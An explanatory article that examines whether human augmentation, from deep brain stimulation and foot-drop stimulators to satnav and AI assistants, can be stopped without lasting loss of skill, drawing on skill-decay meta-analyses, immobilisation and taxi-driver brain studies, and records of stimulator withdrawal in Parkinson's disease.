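# Can human augmentation be reversed without losing the capacity it replaced?

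## What would it mean to reverse an augmentation?

Human augmentation is the use of a device or system, here called an aid, that performs, extends or replaces part of what a person does with body or mind. Aids include brain implants, powered leg braces, pocket calculators, satellite navigation, aircraft autopilots, and AI models that draft text or read medical scans.

Most aids are easy to stop using. A pilot can disengage the autopilot, and a driver can close the map. Removing the aid does not by itself restore what the person could once do without it, but people often use the word "reversible" without distinguishing the two. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by running current through implanted electrodes. Doctors commonly call it reversible because they can switch the current off, although the electrodes may already have scarred a little of the tissue around them.

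Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, defends a narrower use of "reversible" that is also useful for other aids. In the weak sense, a change is reversible if it is not permanent. In the stronger sense, which Pugh calls "full-blooded", someone must also have some control over whether and when the earlier state returns. A common cold is reversible only in the weak sense, because it passes but nobody controls when. A faded skill that takes three months of practice to recover lies somewhere in between, and is of little use to someone who needs it tonight.

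### The right comparison

A long-term user has lost capacity if they perform worse without the aid than they would today had they never used it. Their own earlier performance is the obvious baseline, but it is unreliable.

The two yardsticks differ because people age, fall ill and take on different work whatever they use. A doctor who sees harder cases than five years ago may score worse even if their skill hasn't declined. Foot-drop stimulators show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Many people with multiple sclerosis cannot lift the front of the foot as they step, and the stimulator lifts it by sending a current to a nerve in the lower leg. *Five-Year Follow-up of a Longitudinal Cohort Study* timed such people over ten metres with the device on and off. Their unaided speed fell by about a fifth over five years, from 0.58 to 0.46 metres per second. Multiple sclerosis is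 progressive, and people who have it tend to slow down with or without a stimulator, so the drop alone does not show that the device did harm. The study had no group of never-users, so it cannot show how much of the loss, if any, the device caused.

Even the size of the decline is uncertain. The final analysis included only 38 of the 145 people who began the study, and the most common reason for leaving treatment was that the disease had worsened. At five years, another eight people could complete the walk only with the device on. They had no unaided speed to record, so the comparison excluded the people who relied on the stimulator most.

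Comparing people's performance before and after an augmentation understates the loss when they would have improved without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. Those who never asked for help improved substantially between the first and last phases through practice. An AI user who performed the same in both phases would therefore look unharmed despite missing that improvement. In the last phase, people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for the others. However, participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the difference is not a clean measure of harm.

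Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without a history of using an aid, so they have to use other people to estimate how a user would perform had they never used it. Ideally, they decide at random who gets the aid. Otherwise, they match users with non-users of the same age, training, health and starting ability. This gets harder as an aid spreads. An airline pilot who has never flown with an autopilot is now unusual, and may differ from other pilots in many other ways.

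### Three measures and an invented case

Suppose a person scores 80 on a test of a professional skill before using any aid. After two years with an aid, they score 95 with it and 70 without it. A month of retraining raises their unaided score to 79. A comparable person who also began at 80 but never used the aid now scores 82.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance gap | aided score minus unaided score, at the same time | 95 − 70 = 25 |
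| Unaided shortfall | never-user's score minus the user's unaided score | 82 − 70 = 12 |
| Recovered part | unaided score after retraining minus unaided score before it | 79 − 70 = 9 |
| Remaining shortfall | unaided shortfall minus recovered part | 12 − 9 = 3 |

This person lost 10 points from their own earlier score and then regained 9. Compared with the never-user, they were 12 points behind and are still 3 behind. The second comparison assumes that the never-user's score stays at 82 during the month of retraining. A strict study would give the never-user the same month of practice, because practice also raises the scores of people who have lost nothing.

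A large reliance gap does not by itself show a loss of skill. A never-user who scores 82 unaided might also score 95 when first given the aid, which is a gap of 13 with no skill lost. Improving the aid could widen everyone's gap without changing any of the users. A small gap can also occur alongside a real loss. If a user scores 72 with a mediocre aid and 70 without it, the gap is only 2, but the unaided score is still 12 below the never-user's.

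Education researchers have made a similar distinction for decades. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon (1991) separated changes in performance that occur only while a person works with a tool from more general, longer-lasting changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates this as effects *with* a technology and effects *of* it, which are what the person can do afterwards without it.

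Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes immediate output (Y), such as a finished essay or program, from the change in unaided capability (ΔK = K₁ − K₀), where K₀ and K₁ are capability before and after a period of use. Y can rise while ΔK is positive, zero or negative, so an employer who sees only finished work cannot tell whether staff are becoming more or less skilled. Fan also wants K to cover retention after a delay and transfer to new problems, because smooth performance during practice is a poor guide to lasting learning.

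ΔK alone measures only the change in a score from before to after. Finding the unaided shortfall requires comparing it with the ΔK of a never-user who had the same starting score. In the invented case, the never-user gained 2 points and the user lost 10, so the shortfall is the 12 points shown in the table.

People who score higher with an aid can score lower without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help raised scores while it was available, but the participants who did best with it tended to do worse alone afterwards, with a correlation of −0.31 across 97 people. The correlation is modest, and weaker participants may have relied on the AI more, but it is enough to rule out using aided scores as a substitute for unaided ones.

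### Why a person may do badly alone

A 12-point shortfall could have any of at least five different causes, which call for different remedies. People often call all such losses "deskilling", whatever the cause.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The best evidence of it is a record showing that the person worked competently before having the aid, then got worse the longer they went without practice, but not at tasks they still did unaided. Quick relearning is another sign. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) borrows a distinction from memory research between competence that is lost and competence that remains but is inaccessible. A bad score on the first day without the aid could reflect either, but rapid improvement with practice suggests that much of the skill had survived.

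Sometimes there was no skill to lose, because the aid did the work while the person was meant to be learning. Medical educators call this never-skilling. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, argue that it is harder to detect than skill decay, because assessments that assume earlier competence will show no decline. They also report that there is no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees, so in medicine it remains a plausible risk. Comparing people who trained before the aid arrived with people who trained after it, at the same career stage, would help to detect it. Measuring how quickly people retrain would also help, because someone who never had the skill should learn at roughly a beginner's pace.

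A related term is mis-skilling, which means learning a skill wrongly from an aid's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits this term and the other two to Berzin and Topol. A mis-skilled doctor makes the same mistakes consistently, perhaps confidently, and has to unlearn them before practice can help.

Lower effort or attention can reduce a test score just as lost skill can. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) caution in *When AI performs, what remains?* that a drop measured immediately after an aid is withdrawn may reflect motivation or adjustment to changed conditions. A person who has just lost a convenient tool may be annoyed, or may skip questions they could answer. To distinguish these effects from lost skill, researchers can record time spent and questions abandoned, pay for correct answers, give notice of the change and test again a few days later. If a small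 payment eliminates the deficit, the person still had the skill.

Physical damage is mainly a concern with implants and other aids that act on the body. It tends to appear at the time of surgery or injury, whether or not the person has come to rely on the device. Doctors may be able to detect it with scans or a physical examination. Practice may help a person work around the damage without repairing it.

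Finally, an underlying condition may have worsened while the aid compensated for it. Researchers can check for this by comparing users with people at a similar stage of the same disease who have no device. Where no such group exists, the timing of the change and the state of the muscles can help. In *Functional Benefit and Orthotic Effect of Dorsiflexion-FES in Children*, children with cerebral palsy covered less distance after they began using a walking stimulator. The reduction appeared within a month, probably too soon to be natural decline, and the researchers found no muscle weakness of the kind that disuse would produce. They attributed the change to the device itself.

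These causes can act together. Of the hypothetical person's 12 points, 4 might be due to lack of effort and 8 to faded skill, but you couldn't work out that split from one test score.

### Aids that substitute and aids that train

Some aids do a task for a person, while others make the person practise it and can leave them better at doing it alone. In *Will A.I. Harm Us?*, a Nautilus essay for a general audience, Krakauer called the second kind complementary and gave the example of the abacus, which expert users eventually replace with a mental copy. He called calculators and satellite navigation competitive, because without them "we are no better than when we started." That can already be a shortfall if years of unaided work would have brought improvement. In his 2026 paper, he goes further and says that competitive tools erode the skill.

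A foot-drop stimulator can improve unaided walking as well as assist it. *Habitual Functional Electrical Stimulation Therapy Improves Gait Kinematics and Walking Performance* (van der Linden, Hooper and colleagues, 2014) followed nine people with multiple sclerosis through twelve weeks of use. Its "direct orthotic effect", the difference between walking with the device on and off in one session, is the same as the reliance gap. Its "training effect" is the change in unaided walking over time. Unaided speed rose from 0.79 to 0.89 metres per second and aided speed from 0.86 to 0.94, so the reliance gap narrowed slightly. This evidence is thin because the study was small and had no comparison group. *Gait in individuals with chronic hemiparesis* reports a larger effect in people with weakness on one side of the body, whose speed without the device was 23.8% higher after a year.

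The user's medical condition matters as well as the design of the aid. *Advances in neuroprosthetic management of foot drop* reports a trial in which the gains kept growing for most of a year in people with non-progressive conditions such as stroke. In people with progressive conditions such as multiple sclerosis, the gains fell from 9.1% at about three months to 7.9% at eleven months.

Krakauer's paper turns the distinction into a mathematical model. Let *c* be competence, meaning performance with the tool withdrawn, and *x* the share of steps that the person hands to the tool. Competence then changes at the rate

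*r*(1 − *x*)(*τ* − *c*) − *μxc*

The first part is learning, which grows as people do more of the steps themselves and stops at a ceiling, *τ*. Krakauer calls this ceiling the tool's transparency, meaning how much of its working a user could reproduce in their head. It is high for a map and low for satellite navigation. The second part is decay, which grows as people hand over more steps. In a companion equation, people hand over more steps when the tool is readily available and their own competence has declined.

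When the equations are combined, even a well-trained user's competence collapses once the aid's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes about 0.87. It returns only after availability drops to about 0.38. Between those points, two people with identical access can settle at very different levels of competence, depending on their earlier practice. At an availability of 0.6, the two stable levels are 0.99 and 0.19. If the model is right, using an aid somewhat less will often restore none of the lost competence.

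The model's thresholds come from chosen parameter values, and Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect. The model also omits people who never use tools, so it cannot be used to estimate how far former users fall short of them. Its ceiling on learning remains after the tool is removed, so a driver who gives up satellite navigation can relearn only as much as the device revealed, although real drivers can also learn from maps.

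Language models fall on both sides of Krakauer's distinction. A user who reconstructs and checks an answer may learn the method, while one who just accepts it gets no practice.

### Offloading, dependence and fallback

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill, and only the latter threatens later ability. An accountant who already knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator, but a seven-year-old who uses one may not learn arithmetic.

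A person or organization depends on an aid when stopping it would cause harm or serious difficulty, for bodily, psychological or practical reasons. This can happen without any loss of skill. A firm may have built its deadlines around software, even though its staff could do the same work more slowly without it. A person can be attached to a chatbot without losing any professional skill. People can also lose a skill to a tool they would happily give up. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) likewise treats deskilling and addiction to AI systems as separate risks of over-reliance.

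Fallback is a return to unaided human work when the aid fails, is withdrawn or is no longer trusted. The time available for recovery then matters as much as the final level of recovery. If the invented person's aid fails without warning, the relevant score is 70. An organisation can reach the 79 only if it can wait a month and has kept somebody able to do the retraining.

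## How do unused skills and their brain circuits fade and return?

Researchers who study how skills fade usually train people on a task, keep them away from it for days or months, and test them again. Most of this research doesn't involve aids. The results apply most directly to someone whose aid has taken over a task completely, because that person no longer practises it. Someone who still does part of the work unaided should lose less.

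### How much people lose

The best-known early meta-analysis of skill decay, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises its findings and repeats part of the analysis. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing, while those who went more than a year without practice had lost about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (Tatel gives both figures).

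A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. Someone in the middle of a group who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores. Someone at the 90th percentile drops to about the 61st.

The figure for more than a year comes from only three data points, and about half of all the data came from tests within a week of training. The losses in between do not rise steadily. They were about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months. Skills do not usually improve without practice, so the studies in those two groups probably tested different kinds of task.

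*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills that involve movement, such as typing, resuscitation and golf putting. Arthur's team had sorted studies into unequal bands of time. Tatel and Ackerman instead fitted a straight line:

*L* = *a* + *bt*

Here *L* is the loss in standard deviations, *t* is the number of months without practice, *a* is the line's value for the loss at zero months, and *b* is the extra loss each month. The first four columns of numbers below come from Tatel's dissertation and the last from the 2025 article.

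| What the test measured | Gain from training | *a* | *b* | Predicted loss after 12 months | Half the gain lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.18 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 13 months |
| Both combined | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 11 months |

The last column is calculated from the others. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations, so half the gain is about 0.75. Subtracting the initial 0.25 leaves 0.5, which takes a little over six months to lose at 0.08 a month.

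Nobody forgets a skill instantly, yet *a* is not zero. This is probably because people lose some skill within days, and a straight line cannot follow that early drop. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy data better, but he kept the line because the curves implied that performance would start to improve at some point during disuse.

If the line continued, people would lose all their gains in accuracy shortly after 15 months and in speed after about 27. Those predictions deserve little trust because only 14 of the 493 intervals between training and test in Tatel's main dataset were longer than a year, and he left the two longest, of five and ten years, out of the calculation. The length of the gap also explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses and 5% of the variation in speed losses. The line is an average over very different tasks and predicts any one person's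 losses poorly.

Most of the studies begin with people who have just finished learning a skill. A surgeon with twenty years of practice may well lose skill more slowly. But the studies measure loss from each person's own score at the end of training, so the shortfall when working unaided could be larger.

### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues found that mental tasks faded more than physical ones. Similarly, airline pilots retain hand-eye control better than the thinking skills that flying requires. Tatel's results are consistent with this. When he repeated their 1998 analysis on physical skills alone, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week, whereas Arthur's team had found a loss of about 1.0 between one and seven days. The team's data included people who had memorised nonsense syllables, and Tatel suspects that such artificial tasks account for much of the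 difference.

Accuracy also faded more than speed in the 1998 data, by 1.02 standard deviations compared with 0.33. In Tatel's data, the monthly rates of loss are too close to tell apart. Both measures are hard to interpret because people can trade one for the other. A worker who has lost some skill may slow down to avoid errors, and a test that counts only errors would then miss the loss. In studies that measured both, losses of accuracy and speed correlated at only 0.16.

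Skills for laboratory tasks faded faster than those for real-world tasks, by about 0.11 standard deviations a month for accuracy. Skills for complex tasks tended to last better than those for simple ones. Tatel suggests this is because complex tasks demand more attention and effort during learning. But the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones, and people may have more reason to try hard at real-world tasks, so the data cannot show whether complexity itself helps skills last.

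*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, distinguishes a task's complexity from its mental demands. It found only modest decay in complex tasks but greater decay in tasks with heavier mental demands. It also found greater decay in "closed-loop" tasks, which have a clear beginning and end, than in tasks that require continuous adjustment, such as steering. Tatel found the same contrast between closed-loop and continuous tasks only when a score combined speed and accuracy.

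Occasional practice helps preserve accuracy. In Tatel's data, accuracy faded by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month, but the loss was 0.06 a month slower when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap, even if only in an earlier test. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed, though few of the speed studies offered any such practice.

### How quickly a skill comes back

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus began the experimental study of forgetting in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and timing how long he took to learn them again. He measured what remained by the share of the original learning time that he did not have to repeat. Psychologists call this savings:

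savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

A skill that took 40 hours to learn and 10 hours to regain shows savings of 75%, because relearning took 30 fewer hours than the original 40. Ebbinghaus's own savings were about 58% after twenty minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. These figures form the forgetting curve when plotted against time, falling steeply and then levelling off.

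Textbooks often write the curve as

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

where *R* is the share that remains, *t* is the time since learning, and *S* is the stability of the memory. A larger *S* means slower forgetting, and when *t* equals *S*, about 37% remains. The formula is simple but does not fit Ebbinghaus's results. If *S* matches his 34% after one day, the formula leaves less than 1% after six days, when he still had about 25%. A power function, in which *R* shrinks in proportion to *t* raised to a negative power, usually fits better because it has a longer tail.

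People can relearn physical skills in much less time than they first took to learn them, even after very long gaps. Tatel describes several early studies in which psychologists experimented on themselves. In 1906 Edgar Swift reported practising typing for 50 days, stopping for just over two years, and then retraining for 11 days. If those 11 days brought him back to his old level, he saved 78% of the original training time. Another researcher learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. Across these studies, people had usually got worse but needed less time to relearn the skill than they had spent learning it. Each experiment had only one or two people, so the percentages can't be used to predict how much time others would save.

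Fast relearning can also hide how badly someone performs at first. If a golfer returns after a year, misses the first putt by two feet and then lands the other nine close to the hole, the average of the ten putts still looks respectable. Many studies report only such averages, so Tatel thinks they underestimate decay. In his data, 378 of 1,352 comparisons showed people doing better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those 378 followed gaps longer than a week.

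A bad first attempt matters more in CPR than in golf, because the first chest compressions may decide whether a patient survives. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. He also cites research on tank crews, for whom simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the procedures they had learned. Skills commonly return quickly, but not always, and recovery may require proper retraining.

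### Storage and retrieval

Psychologists have traditionally offered two explanations for skill decay. The memory may weaken without use, or things learned later may interfere with retrieving it. In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed a "new theory of disuse", which gives more weight to the second explanation. They distinguished storage strength, meaning how well someone has learned something, from retrieval strength, meaning how easily it comes to mind now. An old telephone number may have high storage strength but almost no retrieval strength, while the number of this week's hotel room has the reverse.

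A test score reflects only retrieval strength, which falls with disuse and as people learn competing things. In the theory, storage strength builds up with practice and does not fall, which explains why someone can fail a test on the first day and recover within a week. The theory also predicts that people who never acquired a skill will not get this head start when they try to learn it. Relearning should add more to storage strength when retrieval has become difficult, so a gap in practice can make later practice more effective.

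The theory's weak point is that nobody can measure storage strength directly. Researchers infer it from quick relearning, so quick relearning is not independent proof that storage strength is permanent. The theory is also about healthy memory, and gives no reason to expect recovery from brain injury or a progressive disease. But it is a good reason to doubt that a poor first score means a skill is gone.

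Overlearning means continuing to practise after the first perfect performance. Ebbinghaus found that about three extra repetitions of a list saved him one repetition when he relearned it the next day. A 1992 meta-analysis by James Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning improves retention moderately, but the benefit depends on how much extra practice people do and how long they then go without practising.

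The Bjorks' distinction suggests that practice beyond a perfect score helps because storage strength can still rise when the score cannot. Arthur and colleagues similarly argued that learners often reach their best accuracy early and gain an illusion of mastery. Two trainees with the same perfect score may therefore forget at different rates. If so, someone who hands a task to an aid right after passing the exam has less protection against losing the skill than someone who first worked unaided for a few years.

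### Two weeks in a cast

In 2015 the neurologist Nico Dosenbach wore a cast on his healthy right arm, from his fingertips to just below the shoulder, for two weeks. Two other scientists later did the same. Dillan Newbold, Dosenbach and colleagues published the results in the journal *Neuron* in 2020. All three participants were right-handed and aged between 25 and 35. They had a half-hour brain scan every day for about two weeks before wearing the cast, throughout the time they wore it, and for at least two weeks afterwards. Motion sensors recorded how much they used each arm.

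Dosenbach's grip weakened from 124 pounds of force to 90 while he wore a cast, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Previously undetected brain pulses may help circuits survive disuse, injury* (2020). Chauvin, Newbold and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the scans in *Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen* and reported that the three participants lost 27%, 42% and 39% of their grip strength. All three recovered it within a week of having their casts removed.

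The brain areas that control the left and right arms normally show closely matched activity, even when a person is lying still. Within 48 hours of the cast going on, sooner than the researchers expected, the area for the immobile arm had begun to disconnect from the rest of the movement system. Its correlation with the matching area on the other side fell by between 0.23 and 0.86, depending on the person. These changes reversed within two weeks of the cast coming off.

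The disused area became more strongly connected to a network involved in planning and controlling action, and to two deeper structures, the thalamus and the putamen. It also began to produce large, spontaneous pulses of activity, which disappeared after the cast came off. A pressure sensor inside the cast helped the team rule out small hand movements as the cause. Chauvin and colleagues speculate that the pulses help preserve the circuit while it is idle. Nobody has tested this by blocking the pulses and seeing whether recovery slows.

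On the first day without the cast, the participants still used their left arm more than their newly freed right one. Their fine coordination was unimpaired, and by the second day they had returned to their usual arm use. This shows that people can stop using an ability without losing it, and that a large change in brain connectivity need not mean a loss of skill. Brain activity can also change when people gain an ability, as it does after they wear an extra robotic thumb.

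Grip strength is a weak test of skill because it depends on muscle as well as the brain. But *Changes in brain functional connectivity and muscle strength*, a separate study of young women who kept an arm immobile for 14 days, reports changes in strength that were independent of shrinkage in the muscles that bend the elbow. Some earlier studies found that the pathway from brain to muscle became less responsive after disuse, while others found that it became more responsive or did not change.

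The cast study cannot show how someone would recover after years of disuse. Two weeks was long enough to alter brain connections but probably too short to erase habits the participants had practised since childhood. The study included only three adults, all healthy, so it also cannot show how much recovery varies with age or illness. The cast stopped nearly all normal use of the hand, while most aids leave people doing at least some of the task.

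### Working and retired taxi drivers

London taxi drivers offer evidence over a longer period. To get a licence, they must learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 male trainees at the start and rescanned those who returned three to four years later. They also followed 31 men who were not training.

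The hippocampus is a brain region important for memory and navigation. In the 39 trainees who qualified and came back for the second scan, the rear of the hippocampus had gained grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. It had not changed measurably in the 20 who returned after failing to qualify, or in the men who were not training. The groups had looked alike at the start, so the difference did not arise because people with unusual brains chose the job. The successful trainees had studied for about 35 hours a week, roughly twice as long as those who failed. They had also become worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, which suggests their new expertise had a drawback.

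Driving alone does not explain the pattern. *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* compared taxi drivers with bus drivers who had similar driving experience and stress but followed fixed routes. Taxi drivers had more grey matter towards the rear of the hippocampus and less at the front. This difference grew with years of navigating among taxi drivers, but not with experience among bus drivers.

If learning the streets enlarges part of the hippocampus, giving up taxi driving might reverse the change. In *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus*, Woollett (2010) compared a small number of retired taxi drivers with working drivers and describes the result as preliminary evidence of "reverse plasticity". In the retired drivers, the usual pattern of grey matter was reversed, and memory scores had moved back towards normal. Woollett and Maguire likewise say only that this hints at a reversal.

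The caution is justified because the study compared different people, and the retired drivers' brains may already have been different before they retired. The retired drivers were also older, and some may have retired because navigation had become difficult. But ageing alone would not obviously produce more grey matter at the front of the hippocampus, which makes a real reversal more plausible. Confirming it would require scans of the same drivers before and after retirement.

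Even a confirmed change in hippocampal volume would not show how much of London a driver had forgotten. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* reports that, among people in general, one study found no link between hippocampus size and navigation in a virtual environment, and a later study of 90 people found none either. In a juggling experiment Woollett describes, young adults gained grey matter over three months of learning, but the gain had reversed three months after they stopped. Yet jugglers in Swift's early experiments relearned faster than they had first learned, so the tissue that grows during learning may not be what preserves the skill afterwards.

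Retired taxi drivers would be good subjects for measuring savings in relearning after years of disuse. Researchers would need to reteach them routes they once knew and time them against new trainees. They would also need to include routes that neither group had ever learned, because experienced navigators might be quicker at learning any route.

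## What happens when a neural implant is switched off or removed?

Unlike a retired taxi driver, who has stopped using an ability their own brain developed, someone with a neural implant relies partly on an electrical current that can stop without warning. Surgeons place these devices in or near the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve. When an implant stops, some patients return to their earlier condition within an hour, a few become dangerously ill, and a few others stay well.

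### Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. People with the disease become slow and stiff, and many have a tremor. The main drug, levodopa, raises dopamine levels, but after some years its effects become uneven, and deep brain stimulation becomes an option. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. Unless the battery is rechargeable, the patient needs another operation every four or five years to replace it.

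The pulses change the activity of the circuits that control movement but do not bring back the lost cells, so symptoms return when the pulses stop, usually quickly. In *Reduced pre-movement subthalamic beta desynchronization marks motor deficit in Parkinson's disease*, researchers waited only 15 to 75 minutes after switching off the pulses, because earlier work had found this long enough for the effect on movement to wear off.

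*Deep brain stimulation in Early Onset Parkinson's disease* reports motor scores for 42 patients tested without medication. Higher scores mean worse movement. The average was 52.8 before surgery. A year later, it was 26.7 with stimulation on and 52.4 with it off. Patients therefore scored about 26 points worse with stimulation off, but their unaided movement was no worse than before surgery. Parkinson's lasts decades, so a one-year result does not rule out a later loss.

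The result of such a test can depend on how long the device has been off. *Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation for essential tremor* reports on twelve people with a different movement disorder, whose benefit from stimulation had faded. Their tremor worsened sharply when the current stopped and had partly eased three days later. A test in the first hour would have overstated how badly they did without the device.

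### Withdrawal syndrome

When deep brain stimulation stops, some people with Parkinson's disease develop a potentially life-threatening withdrawal syndrome. It begins within hours to days of the device failing in someone who has had it for a long time, according to the German Society of Neurology's guidance, set out in *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024). The person becomes much less able to move and develops a fever. Automatic functions such as blood pressure control may fail, and the blood contains high levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases.

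The guideline's diagnostic criteria also include a temporary failure to respond to levodopa and recovery once effective stimulation resumes. Doctors can confirm recovery only after it happens, so they need to act before they can check every criterion.

Most people whose stimulation stops do not develop the syndrome. In *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 210 people with stimulators. The battery had shut down in 28, and there were three cases of withdrawal severe enough to need intensive care. Most of the others stayed stable or had only a temporary worsening of movement.

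The paper's headline rate of severe withdrawal is 1.4% (3 of 210 people). But 182 of those people had no recorded shutdown, so they were not at risk. Among the 28 whose device stopped, the rate was about 11%, though with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 28%. Two of the three patients with severe withdrawal lost stimulation because of an empty battery, and the third because of an infected pulse generator.

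The German guideline describes the records of 434 patients at another hospital. Surgeons had removed parts of the system from 15 of them because of infection, leaving them without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve could wait at home, despite severe difficulty moving. The other three developed withdrawal syndrome, and two of them died. Three in 15 is a higher rate than three in 28, but these patients waited a long time for a new device, and infection can also trigger a similar crisis in people with Parkinson's disease who have no implant.

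Drugs often fail to end the crisis. In one group of patients, movement kept deteriorating even on more than 3 grams a day of medication that replaces or imitates dopamine. The main treatment is to restart stimulation as soon as possible. After an infection, surgeons normally wait at least six weeks before implanting a new generator, so that the infection does not spread to it. In five patients with withdrawal syndrome, they implanted one after an average of 23 days, on the other side of the chest. All five survived and regained independence in daily life within the following year.

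Doctors can reverse the crisis only by restoring stimulation. Switching off the current does not bring back the patient's earlier state, so the treatment is not reversible in Pugh's stronger sense. The patient's dependence on the device also makes battery checks a safety measure. The guideline recommends them every six months at first and more often as the battery runs down.

### Dependence on the current or a worsening disease

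One explanation for the syndrome is that the brain adapts to stimulation. Over the years, the pathways that respond to dopamine may become less sensitive, and movement circuits may reorganise around the pulses. When the pulses stop, the circuits cannot work properly and drugs cannot compensate. The rival explanation is that the disease kept advancing while the device masked its symptoms. A patient whose device stops after ten years would then be in the condition they would have reached without it.

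The disease advances during treatment. *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation* followed patients from a randomised trial, testing them without medication but with stimulation on. At two years, those with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus scored 35% better than before surgery, but at seven years they scored only 17% better. Across the trial, early improvements in slowness and in symptoms such as poor balance shrank, while tremor improved most. The subthalamic group's overall benefit rose to 33% at ten years, but only 28 of these patients had data then, compared with 49 at seven years. The patients doing best may have been the most likely to return for testing.

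Stimulation also continues to help as the disease advances. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* found that it still reduced motor symptoms by 39% in 30 patients tested 8 to 15 years after surgery. Someone whose device fails at that stage loses a large benefit and is left with more advanced disease than they had before surgery.

A small trial of early treatment helps to show what Parkinson's disease does by itself. It randomly assigned thirty people with mild Parkinson's to drugs alone or drugs plus stimulation. Every six months for two years, they stopped all treatment for a week, and nobody in the completed trial cut a week short. Stoehr, Pazira and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease*, interviewed ten of them more than a decade later. Nine had tried another week without treatment at year 11, and six of those had given up early. The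 nine came from both arms and included people who had never had a stimulator, so dependence on stimulation cannot be the only reason stopping became harder. Going without their drugs may also have caused much of the difficulty.

The same trial showed no sign that early stimulation sped up the disease. According to *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, the group that received it had a lower risk of worsening tremor after five years and needed fewer drugs. The review adds that most specialists do not think stimulation alters the underlying disease in people, though some disagree.

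This evidence is about gradual decline, whereas withdrawal syndrome is sudden. Rapid recovery when stimulation resumes, after high doses of drugs have failed, fits the dependence explanation better. But it is not conclusive, because people with Parkinson's disease and no implant also have crises in which levodopa stops working for days. Advanced disease may make a person vulnerable to such a crisis, and losing stimulation may be one of several triggers.

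If dependence builds up over time, stopping should become riskier the longer someone has used the device. The guideline lists more than five years of stimulation as a risk factor, but it also lists more than fifteen years of disease, and people who have had a stimulator for longer have usually been ill for longer too.

The three severe cases in the 2026 study do not fit either risk factor well. The patients had used stimulation for seven, two and four years and had been ill for 13, 10 and 11 years, while half of the people who had a shutdown had been ill for more than 20 years. Three people are too few to overturn the guideline, but the guideline also rests on few cases. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues consider the rarity of severe withdrawal consistent with dependence in a small subset of patients, but it is equally consistent with a small subset having an especially fragile form of the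 disease.

### Planned discontinuation

Stopping can also be a deliberate choice. *Risk-Benefit Considerations in Deep Brain Stimulation Discontinuation for Late-Stage Parkinson's Disease* (Antenucci, Gozzi and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 people at one Italian hospital whose batteries were due for replacement. Doctors, patients or families had decided that the likely benefit no longer justified another operation. The patients were 74 on average, had used stimulation for almost 11 years and were severely disabled.

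Fifteen of the 25 patients managed on drugs alone for a year. The other ten needed another treatment within three months. Six received a new pulse generator, after an average of 18 days, and four began receiving levodopa gel directly into the intestine. Four of the six who resumed stimulation had rapidly become slower and stiffer and did not improve on more levodopa. Their condition resembled at least part of the withdrawal syndrome, even though their doctors had planned to stop the stimulation.

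The people who managed on drugs had used stimulation for longer than the others, an average of 12.3 years compared with 8.6. Each additional year was associated with 47% lower odds of needing further treatment. On its own, this result contradicts the idea that dependence keeps growing with use.

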